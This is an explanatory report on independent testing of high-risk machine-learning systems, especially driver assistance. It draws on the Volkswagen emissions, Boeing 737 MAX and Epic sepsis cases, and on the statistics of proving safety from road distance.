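# Independent testing of high-risk machine-learning systems and the manufacturers' data it needs

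## What is independent testing, and which machine-learning systems count as high-risk?

Independent testing, or third-party testing, is the examination of a product by an organisation that does not make it, sell it or buy it for its own use. EU law has long required it for lifts and many medical devices, and German car owners know it from the inspection their cars undergo every couple of years. Products of the same kind now use machine learning, a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers use it to find tumours in scans and to steer and brake cars. The company that trains such software usually holds most of the evidence about how it behaves, including crash reports and the results of its own trials. Testers, regulators and carmakers now disagree about how much of that evidence outsiders should see, especially when the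 software assists a driver.

### First, second and third parties

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It uses "conformity assessment" as the general term for demonstrating that something meets stated requirements, and classifies this work by who does it.

In first-party testing, the manufacturer tests its own product. For example, a carmaker's engineers drive a prototype towards a dummy pedestrian on the company's track and record whether the car brakes. If the carmaker hires a consultant to run the test but controls the work, ISO/IEC still count it as first-party, so using an outside firm does not by itself make a test independent. Second-party testing comes from the customer's side, as when a rental firm tries out a model's lane-keeping before ordering a few thousand cars. In third-party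 testing, a laboratory with no stake in selling or using the car runs the braking trial.

The standards bodies define the customer's side more broadly than most people would. They include consumer advocacy organisations, and regulators who enforce laws that protect consumers, because both represent users. In arguments about car safety, people normally call such testers independent. They are also independent under the plainer definition above, because a consumer organisation may buy a car, but only to test it.

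ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A laboratory that is independent of a carmaker may still not be impartial if it hopes for more work from that carmaker.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

In everyday speech, "testing" refers to several activities that produce different kinds of evidence. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC, and each has an example from cars.

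| Activity | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure | Measures the highest speed at which a car still stops short of a dummy pedestrian |
| Inspection | Examines the product and judges whether it conforms, against detailed requirements or by professional judgement | Checks an individual customer's car for a cracked windscreen in front of the camera |
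| Audit | Gathers information and evaluates objectively how far a product, process or organisation fulfils requirements | Visits the manufacturer and traces how its staff handled reported faults before they released new software |
| Certification | States, as a third party, that the product fulfils the requirements | Issues a certificate for an emergency braking system |

A good result in one row is little evidence about the others. For example, an auditor may find a company's fault-handling in excellent order although its cars brake too late. Certification is a statement based on existing evidence and adds no measurement of its own. ISO/IEC warn that it carries no legal guarantee by itself. When the manufacturer makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". In accreditation, an authorised body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.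 The standards organisations do none of this work. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that wants a certificate has to find an external certification body.

### The kinds of tester

In Europe, a state body called a type-approval authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt or the RDW in the Netherlands, decides whether a new car model meets the rules and may be sold. A ruling that it does is called type approval. The authority can run the tests itself or rely on a technical service, an organisation it has designated to test vehicles and report back.

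For medical devices, lifts and some other products, an EU state instead designates a notified body. This body examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system and issues the certificate itself, without a separate decision by an authority on each product.

Inspection companies are commercial firms that often hold several of these roles at once. The best known in Germany carry the name TÜV, a German abbreviation for "technical inspection association". ETSC's *Members*, an older profile from a Brussels road-safety group, put the number of periodic inspections by TÜV companies in Germany at 10 million a year. TÜV Rheinland reported revenue of €2.98 billion for 2025, of which 27% came from mobility.

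Consumer-test organisations such as Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars, cannot keep a car model off the market and rely on publicity instead. Academic researchers have no official mandate and usually no right to the manufacturer's records, so they tend to work with cars they can buy or borrow. They can, however, study questions that regulations don't cover.

### What machine learning changes for a tester

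In an ordinary cruise control, a programmer writes a rule that opens the throttle a little when the car is slower than the chosen speed. A tester can read the rule, compare it with the specification and try the cases where it might go wrong. But nobody can completely test large pieces of ordinary software. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, describes how notified bodies for medical devices dealt with this problem under earlier EU rules. Checks on the finished product gave too little assurance about software, so the notified bodies also expected to assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, including how it develops software and follows it up after sale.

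Machine learning also leaves the tester without a readable rule. Developers show a model many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Engineers can still specify that a car must brake for pedestrians, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian. The number of possible colour pictures of 1,280 by 960 pixels, with the usual 256 brightness steps per colour, has almost nine million digits. Nearly all of those pictures are meaningless noise, but the tester still has to find the few that occur on a road and that the model gets wrong.

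A model's behaviour therefore depends on its training examples. If hardly any training pictures show a wheelchair user in falling snow, the model may perform badly in that situation, and nothing in the program code would reveal it. The Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria made a similar point in its November 2023 paper *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*. It added that developers sometimes struggle to make sure nobody has tampered with their training data, that the complexity of deep neural networks makes malfunctions harder to detect from outside, and that most models give no well-founded measure of their own uncertainty. The paper also warned of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, as when a model trained on simulated data is used in the real world. A driving system trained mostly on Californian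 roads and sold in Norway would raise the same concern.

TÜV Austria rejects the idea that functional guarantees are unattainable, and it objects to certificates based on paperwork alone. It wants the manufacturer to define the intended use so precisely that a tester can draw random samples from it. The tester then sets minimum performance according to the risk and checks the model statistically on independent samples. This is workable for scans from a hospital archive. It is much harder for driving, because nobody has a list of all future traffic situations to sample from, and rare situations cause much of the harm. The company sells a test procedure based on these steps and reports success with driver assistance and medical diagnosis, but gives no figures.

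Software updates are the other big change. A manufacturer can send a new version over the mobile network to every compatible car within days, and any new weakness goes with it, whereas a worn brake disc endangers only one car. Manufacturers train new versions of most driver-assistance models centrally before distributing them, and the models do not keep learning in the customer's car. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for the digital society, recommends re-auditing AI systems periodically for this reason, and because a system may also work differently when its surroundings change.

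### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving systems into levels, and both regulators and carmakers use them.

| Level | What the system controls | Monitoring the road | Fallback at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuously; at most warnings and brief interventions | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
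| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All driving, under set conditions | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 | All driving, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All driving, everywhere | System | System |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance. The driver must supervise constantly and stays responsible, even if the car steers itself through a whole town. Level 3 and above is automated driving, and the driver may stop watching the road while the system is driving. The levels describe who has which duty, not how capable the system is, so a Level 2 system that handles roundabouts may be more capable than a Level 3 system that works only in motorway traffic jams. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, is a Level 2 system despite its original name.

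Level 2 systems are in one respect harder to test than Level 4 systems, because their safety depends both on the software and on whether a person notices its mistakes in time. Testing the software alone therefore can't show whether a Level 2 system is safe. At Level 4, there may be no driver to consider. TÜV testers examined such a self-driving vehicle for the first time in 2026, according to the trade magazine Autohaus's report *TÜV prüft autonom fahrendes Fahrzeug*.

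### Which systems are high-risk

A high-risk system, in the broad sense, is one whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. This includes software that helps to diagnose cancer or helps an authority decide who receives a benefit, but not a program that suggests music. Driver assistance also counts, even though a human supervises it, because a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in a second, and a wrong steering movement may leave the driver less than a second to react.

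General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are harder to classify, because the harm they can do depends on what they are built into. Connected AI systems raise a related problem. TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, argued in written evidence to the German parliament (*Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog*, 2022) that their risk comes from how they work together, and that assessors should therefore classify the whole. That seems right for a car, where misreading a speed sign is harmless until another component brakes because of it.

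The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" more narrowly, by listing products and uses, and leaves cars largely to their own type-approval law.

### The TÜV-Verband proposal

TÜV-Verband has pressed for compulsory independent testing for years. It made its most detailed demands in July 2023 in *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), a set of recommendations for the EU institutions' negotiations over the final text of the AI Act. The association opposed letting makers of stand-alone high-risk software declare their own products compliant. It argued that a notified body should have to certify any system the law classes as high-risk, because only an independent examination can rule out the provider's conflict of interest.

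The association's second demand was that notified bodies should generally have access to everything necessary for the assessment, such as the source code and the training or validation data (validation data are examples that developers hold back to check a model during development). Both the Council and the Parliament wanted to limit that access sharply. TÜV-Verband found this unjustified, because testing organisations already have strict duties to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. The examples are an odd choice for driver assistance, because source code reveals little about a trained model, and the association mentioned neither the weights nor the records of cars in use.

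It also backed a four-year limit on certificates, arguing that AI systems keep changing. But makers may replace a product's software several times a year, so the limit's usefulness would depend heavily on whether a major update triggers a new assessment. The association had asked for that requirement in 2022, when a draft of the Act dropped it.

In the same evidence to parliament, TÜV-Verband gave other arguments for outside testers. It cited the precedent of medical devices and lifts, and pointed to accreditation as proof of competence. It also said that, in its members' experience with other products, manufacturers often lack the skill or equipment for a full examination. That would matter a good deal if it were true of AI, but the association offered no data for it, and the firms that train the largest driving models probably know more about them than any inspection company does. In 2023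 the association conceded that comprehensive test tools for general-purpose models did not yet exist, but replied that this hampers the developer's own assessment just as much.

Lawmakers only partly adopted TÜV-Verband's position. The Act lets providers assess most stand-alone high-risk software themselves, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In September 2026 the association widened its demands, calling for compulsory tests of the most powerful AI models before release, by public authorities or by independent testers with a public mandate.

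TÜV-Verband's members sell the assessments that it wants the law to require. TÜV SÜD (2025) offers voluntary certificates of conformity with the AI Act. The TÜV organisations announced in a press release of November 2026 that their joint AI certification programme would start regular operation in 2027 (TÜV-Verband, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). The German parliament's register of lobbyists also lists contact addresses at TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland for the association's chairman and his two deputies (Lobbyregister, 2024). These ties are a reason to look for evidence from people who would not earn money from the rule, but they don't make the association's arguments wrong. The Weizenbaum Institute, which is not an inspection company, also recommends mandatory third-party audits.

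## Why might a manufacturer's own tests not be enough?

TÜV-Verband's main argument for outside testers was the manufacturer's conflict of interest. There are at least three other reasons to doubt a company's tests of its own product. They call for different remedies, and some have better evidence than others.

### Four arguments

A manufacturer gains from a favourable result. If a new braking system fails a trial a month before launch, the company loses sales and pays for more development, and the engineer who reports the failure becomes unpopular. Even if nobody lies, staff may look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one.

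The manufacturer also chooses the test, the comparison and what it publishes. It can run ten honest trials and publish only the best three, or compare its cars on motorways with human drivers on all roads. Critics often say that Tesla's published crash statistics make the second kind of comparison. A law that specified the test and required companies to publish every result would remove much of this freedom, even if the company's own staff still did the testing.

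A manufacturer's testers share its designers' assumptions. If the designers assume that drivers look up when a chime sounds, the test team will probably run its trials with a working chime and an attentive driver. Honest, well-funded testers can make this mistake, and so can outsiders if they adopt the same assumptions.

Finally, buyers and bystanders cannot check the product themselves. A buyer can judge on a test drive whether the seats are comfortable, but not whether the car recognises a wheelchair user at night, and the wheelchair user never chose the car. If the manufacturer's tests were wrong, few people outside the company would notice.

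*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this last argument to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It adds that companies that assess themselves have a poor record in other industries. The Weizenbaum Institute's paper, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), also objects that self-assessment contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. Neither group is entirely disinterested. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and two of the Weizenbaum paper's nine authors work for a TÜV company, so the institute's support for compulsory audits is less independent than it looks. The record in other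 industries is therefore worth examining directly.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In late 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, was looking for someone to measure the exhaust of European diesel cars on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

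For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They were mainly interested in nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. The legal limit for these gases was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official test cycle on rollers in its own laboratory.

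| Car | On the road | In the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it on the mountain road | Not tested |

WVU Today, the university's news service, later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

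In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and CARB announced that software in the cars detected the official test and switched on the full emissions controls only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen admitted the deception after the agencies demanded an explanation.

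This is very direct evidence of the conflict of interest, because the company deliberately deceived the regulator to sell cars. It also supports the argument that buyers can't check, because no owner can measure nitrogen oxides and the cars had been on sale for years before anyone discovered the deception. Shared assumptions played no part, since whoever wrote the software knew what it did. Regulators, rather than Volkswagen, chose the test, and the company took advantage of knowing it in advance.

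So an independent laboratory had tested these cars and passed them. A test that the software did not recognise exposed the problem, and an outside tester who only repeats a published procedure gives much weaker protection. The EPA drew the same conclusion. According to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added screening for such software to its routine oversight a week after the announcement. Even without any deceit, a driving model could similarly pass a well-known official test but perform worse on the road if its developers trained it heavily on the test's scenarios.

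The road measurements alone could not prove cheating. Researchers at the European Commission had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain routes, and this could have an innocent explanation, since some exhaust-cleaning systems work poorly in slow city traffic. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had driven. It took authorities with legal power over Volkswagen to find out why the readings were so high.

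### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to employees of the aircraft manufacturer. The FAA describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the unit's testing is still first-party because the testers work for Boeing. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered new flight-control software called MCAS (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

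MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The sensor gave false readings on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board both aircraft.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how Boeing tested for this hazard. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser, the control surface at the tail, as an unwanted MCAS activation would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor behind such an activation. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore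 had to deal with several problems at once, with no obvious common cause, rather than the single problem Boeing had tested.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it immediately. The crews of the two accident flights, and of an earlier flight with the same fault, all reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. This is the best evidence in the three cases for the argument about shared assumptions. However, Boeing had taken its assumptions from FAA guidance, so an outside laboratory working from the same guidance might well have run the same simulator trial unless it had a reason to question that guidance.

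Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in 2020, found that four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, and found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share it. A tester who saw only the results Boeing chose to submit would not have learned of it.

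The committee's evidence on conflicts of interest is more mixed. In 2013, one of these employees agreed to present MCAS as part of an existing function, in a discussion where Boeing staff worried that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The survey measured only perceptions, and most respondents did not say they perceived such pressure. Still, a separate audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog (OIG, 2021) also concluded that the arrangement did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

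The auditors also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If that is right, following the existing process more strictly would not have prevented the accidents. Passengers couldn't check the software, and even the pilots were mostly unaware that it existed. The FAA has since tightened the rules. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, manufacturers must now investigate every allegation of interference with delegated staff, who may speak to the agency's officials at any time.

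The MCAS lesson about human reactions also applies to Level 2 driving systems, even though MCAS did not use machine learning. If a carmaker tests a sudden steering error on an alert employee who knows that something is about to happen, it repeats the mistake Boeing made in its simulator trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model that continually calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's own data. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a fairly simple formula with weights fitted to data from past patients.

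Researchers commonly measure such models by their AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to patients in about 38,000 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Results from outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level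 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later validation, suggests several reasons for the gap. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting what the doctor had already recognized. A collision warning that relied on the driver's own braking would have the same flaw. Epic had also measured success against something other than a clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

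All of this supports the argument that the developer chooses the test and the comparison, though none of it is evidence of bad faith. The same assumptions may also have shaped both the choice of clues and the definition of success, if the same people decided both.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the systems comparable, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases counted.

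| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients flagged who did develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own AUROC for this version was 0.83 to 0.86. The outsiders' results were about the same or better, which is good evidence that developers don't always exaggerate. The old version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had since changed the features that earlier studies objected to, which suggests that outside criticism can work.

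A hospital may learn little about the model it is buying from even an accurate AUROC. Of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged some 25 of them, along with roughly 160 patients who did not have it. Nurses who respond to the alerts care about the ratio of correct to false alerts, and a company that advertised only an accurate AUROC would leave it out.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. With those patients included, the model caught about 42% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, not 60%. Epic had also trained the new version on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to grade it, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). This shared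 definition may explain some of the agreement between Epic's figures and the researchers'.

The hospitals could run this test because they owned the patient records. In ISO/IEC's terms it was second-party testing, since the researchers' institutions were customers. The hospitals are an exception to the claim that buyers can't check, although Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them. The researchers also got Epic's AUROC from a video call with two of the company's employees, which not every buyer can arrange. Patients can't check anything, and car owners have no archive comparable to the hospitals' records.

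### The case for the manufacturer's own tests

Manufacturers know their systems best. They have the training data, the discarded versions and the records of earlier faults, and they can usually run far more trials than an outsider. The 737 MAX is an example. Boeing's own test pilot discovered the slow reaction, and in 2016 one of its delegated employees raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. No outsider had found these problems, but Boeing failed to act on what it knew or share it. That is a reason to give outsiders access to a manufacturer's test results rather than to replace its tests.

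Outsiders can also test the wrong thing, as CARB's laboratory did when it ran the Volkswagens through the official test cycle. Outside testers, like companies, make choices that change the result. When Wong and colleagues scored each of the model's frequent predictions separately instead of scoring each hospital stay as a whole, the AUROC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Both figures are valid, but a critic would quote the lower one and a salesman the higher. Some third-party testers have also done their job badly.

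The threat of lawsuits and recalls also gives a company a strong motive to find faults before its customers do. This threat probably works best when harm is easy to see and trace. Nobody can trace an asthma attack to one particular Volkswagen, and a missed case of sepsis may look like an illness taking its course. Car crashes are easy to see, but without the car's records it can be hard to show whether the driver or the software was at fault. Air crashes are highly visible and investigators look for the cause each time, yet the prospect of liability did not make Boeing fix MCAS in time.

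Well-known failures such as Volkswagen and the 737 MAX show that a manufacturer's tests can fail in each of these ways, but not how often they do. These cases are a selected sample, because faults that engineers quietly corrected for fear of a recall, and company tests that turned out to be right, get little attention. Luck also affects which failures come to light. Slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia emissions centre, state that "serendipity played a major role" in the Volkswagen discovery. For Epic's two versions, the developer's and outsiders' results differed clearly in one case and matched closely in the other. Two comparisons are too few to estimate how often such gaps occur in medical models, let alone in driving systems.

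Better evidence would come from comparisons set up before the result is known, and Boeing provides a recent example. From September 2025, the company and FAA inspectors alternated weeks doing the final safety checks on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the agency decided to let Boeing do all of these checks again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This counts in Boeing's favour, though its staff knew the FAA was looking at their results. The comparison also covered only the checks that clear an individual aircraft for delivery. These can catch a badly fitted part, but the problem with MCAS was in the design, which the FAA had approved.

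## How much can be learned by testing a car from the outside?

The engineers who exposed the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars needed only three cars and portable measuring equipment. Outsiders can test driver assistance in much the same way, without the manufacturer's help. But a dirty diesel pollutes on every trip, while a good driving system may fail badly only once in many thousands of kilometres, so a tester who borrows the car for a week will probably see it drive well.

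### A test on the track

Track tests get round this by staging the dangerous moment. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car detects the end of a traffic jam. On a straight, dry lane in daylight, she places a soft dummy that looks like a stationary car to cameras and radar. The test car approaches it with the driver assistance switched on. She might start at 80 km/h and raise the speed in steps. A car that brakes hard needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 80 metres from 130 km/h, so the system has to recognise the target much earlier at higher speeds.

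She also fixes the pass criterion before the first run. A run that passes "slows by at least 40 km/h before impact" can still fail the stricter "does not touch the dummy". Finally, she repeats the run, because the light and the car's position in the lane vary slightly between runs, and a model that recognises the target once may miss it the next time.

A tester learns little from repeating a scenario a few times. If a car fails the scenario with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five passes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, all of the same scenario at the same speed.

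### Three outside assessments

Euro NCAP assesses driver assistance in two ways. Its star rating for new cars has had four parts since January 2026, and the first, called "Safe Driving", includes driver monitoring. It also publishes a separate grading of assisted driving on motorways and roads between towns. The protocol for this grading covers how the car keeps the driver engaged, how well it controls speed and steering, and what it does when the system fails, the driver stops responding or a collision is imminent. Manufacturers also earn points for how well their handbooks and marketing explain the system, according to an Auto Express reporter who watched a test under the 2024 version of the protocol.

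Under Euro NCAP's balance principle, strong assistance cannot make up for a driver who has stopped paying attention. In the first gradings, in 2020, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for driver engagement. Euro NCAP counted the lower figure and graded the car "Moderate". RoadSafe's *Euro NCAP releases Assisted Highway Driving Gradings* reports "wide differences" between manufacturers in a later round of five cars.

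When a test procedure is published, manufacturers can prepare their cars for it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) also encourages manufacturers to liaise with the laboratory while it prepares the test. This helps to avoid mistakes, such as a wrongly adjusted setting, but it also means that the manufacturer knows what to expect. Real roads are harder to prepare for, and ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) welcomes the decision to check whether cars show the correct speed limit on real roads as well as on the track. The assisted-driving grading still leaves out city streets, where FSD Supervised also drives.

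The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, concentrated on the driver in its first ratings of "partial automation safeguards", published in March 2024. Its testers looked away from the road or took their hands off the wheel, and recorded how quickly and insistently the car warned them. IIHS rated one of 14 systems "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including both of Tesla's. It tested Tesla software from before a December 2023 recall meant to improve driver monitoring, so Tesla's ratings were partly out of date when they appeared. The ratings do not measure whether a car avoids obstacles.

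In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-media company, ran 36 car models through six hazards on a closed stretch of motorway, including roadworks and a crashed car at night, and ran further tests in city traffic. No model passed all six motorway hazards. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best with five each, while Xiaomi's SU7 passed one. A Huawei-led car alliance, whose models also failed several hazards, refused to comment on the "so-called test". A stronger objection is that a single pass or failure per hazard is very little evidence of how often a car would fail, and a ranking based on such results could easily change if Dongchedi repeated the test.

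Tesla did best in Dongchedi's motorway test but poorly with IIHS. The results are compatible because Dongchedi tested whether the car avoids obstacles, while IIHS tested whether it keeps its driver alert. A buyer who saw only one of the results would get a misleading picture of the car.

All three organisations also chose their scenarios. A car that hits a dummy in one run out of ten may be dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on how often the situation occurs on real roads, and a track test cannot measure that.

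### The arithmetic of rare events

The alternative is to drive on public roads and count what goes wrong. Suppose that serious events happen independently, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving N kilometres without one is then e^(−rN). Even a dangerous system may get through N kilometres by luck, so we look for the highest rate at which this is still plausible. Statisticians usually set the threshold at a probability of 5%. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if no event occurs in N kilometres, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N.

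Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars would have to drive that distance without a death, which would take about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

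Even then, the developer would have shown only that its system is probably no worse than the average. Measuring the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 deaths, because the relative error in a count is about one over its square root, and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the American rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The distances behind Tesla's first European approval are much shorter. The Dutch authority RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions 1.8 million kilometres of European driving used in its assessment, and about 24 million kilometres that customers had driven by June 2026 "without any relevant incidents".

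| Distance without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Compared with the US death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km | 1 per 600,000 km | About 250 times as high |
| 24 million km | 1 per 8 million km | About 18 times as high |
| 443 million km (275 million miles) | 1 per 148 million km | The same |

The first row is a best case because it assumes that nothing happened in those 1.8 million kilometres, which RDW did not say. Neither Dutch distance could show that the system's death rate is as low as an average American driver's. 24 million kilometres are too few to tell, so the result does not suggest that the system is 18 times as deadly.

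Less driving is needed to test for ordinary collisions. Manually driven Teslas in Europe have about one collision every two million kilometres, so six million kilometres without one would be enough to show that FSD Supervised does no worse. But Tesla itself counted three collisions in the Netherlands in 23.6 million kilometres up to early June (Alvarez 2026, *Netherlands*), so "no relevant incidents" cannot have meant "no collisions". All three happened away from motorways, in 7.0 million kilometres of driving. Manually driven Teslas would be expected to have five collisions over that distance on such roads. Even if the system were no safer, three or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so Tesla had little evidence for its claim that the system was 1.6 times safer on these roads.

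### What the formula assumes

The bound holds only if the rate stays constant, and a software update can change it. Someone must also notice and record every event. The kilometres driven must resemble those the system will drive later, which is doubtful if most of them come from dry motorways in spring. Deaths are also not quite independent, because one crash can kill several people.

The supervising driver is a bigger problem. If the system steers towards a cyclist and the driver pulls the car back, the collision count stays at zero. The bound therefore applies to the software and the driver together. Suppose drivers catch 99 out of 100 dangerous mistakes. A collision rate of one per 8 million kilometres would then be compatible with a dangerous mistake every 80,000 kilometres, and collisions would become more frequent if drivers came to trust the system and watched less closely. The 1.8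 million kilometres also came from test vehicles, whose drivers were probably more alert than an ordinary owner.

Testers would learn more about the software from a count of interventions, the times when a driver takes over from it. Tesla keeps such a count. Former employees told Reuters (2026) that two large screens in a Utah office showed how far cars travelled between interventions, and one former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market". Such counts need interpretation, because drivers also take over when they simply prefer another lane. An outsider with a single car can record interventions too, but will see few in dangerous situations.

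### Tesla's claim of "ten times safer"

A manufacturer with a large fleet can largely avoid the problem of small numbers. Tesla's customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD Supervised by February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is close to the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate reasonably well, but Tesla's safety report gives no figures for deaths. It lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada. The random error on that count is only about 7%, so any conclusion about safety depends almost entirely on what Tesla compares the collision rate with.

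In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the company's chair repeated the claim in November. The claim was based on the average distance between crashes. Hareyan reported figures for the third quarter of 2025 that show how such a ratio is calculated. Tesla counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its simpler system for motorways, which is about nine times the 702,000 miles it gave as the national average.

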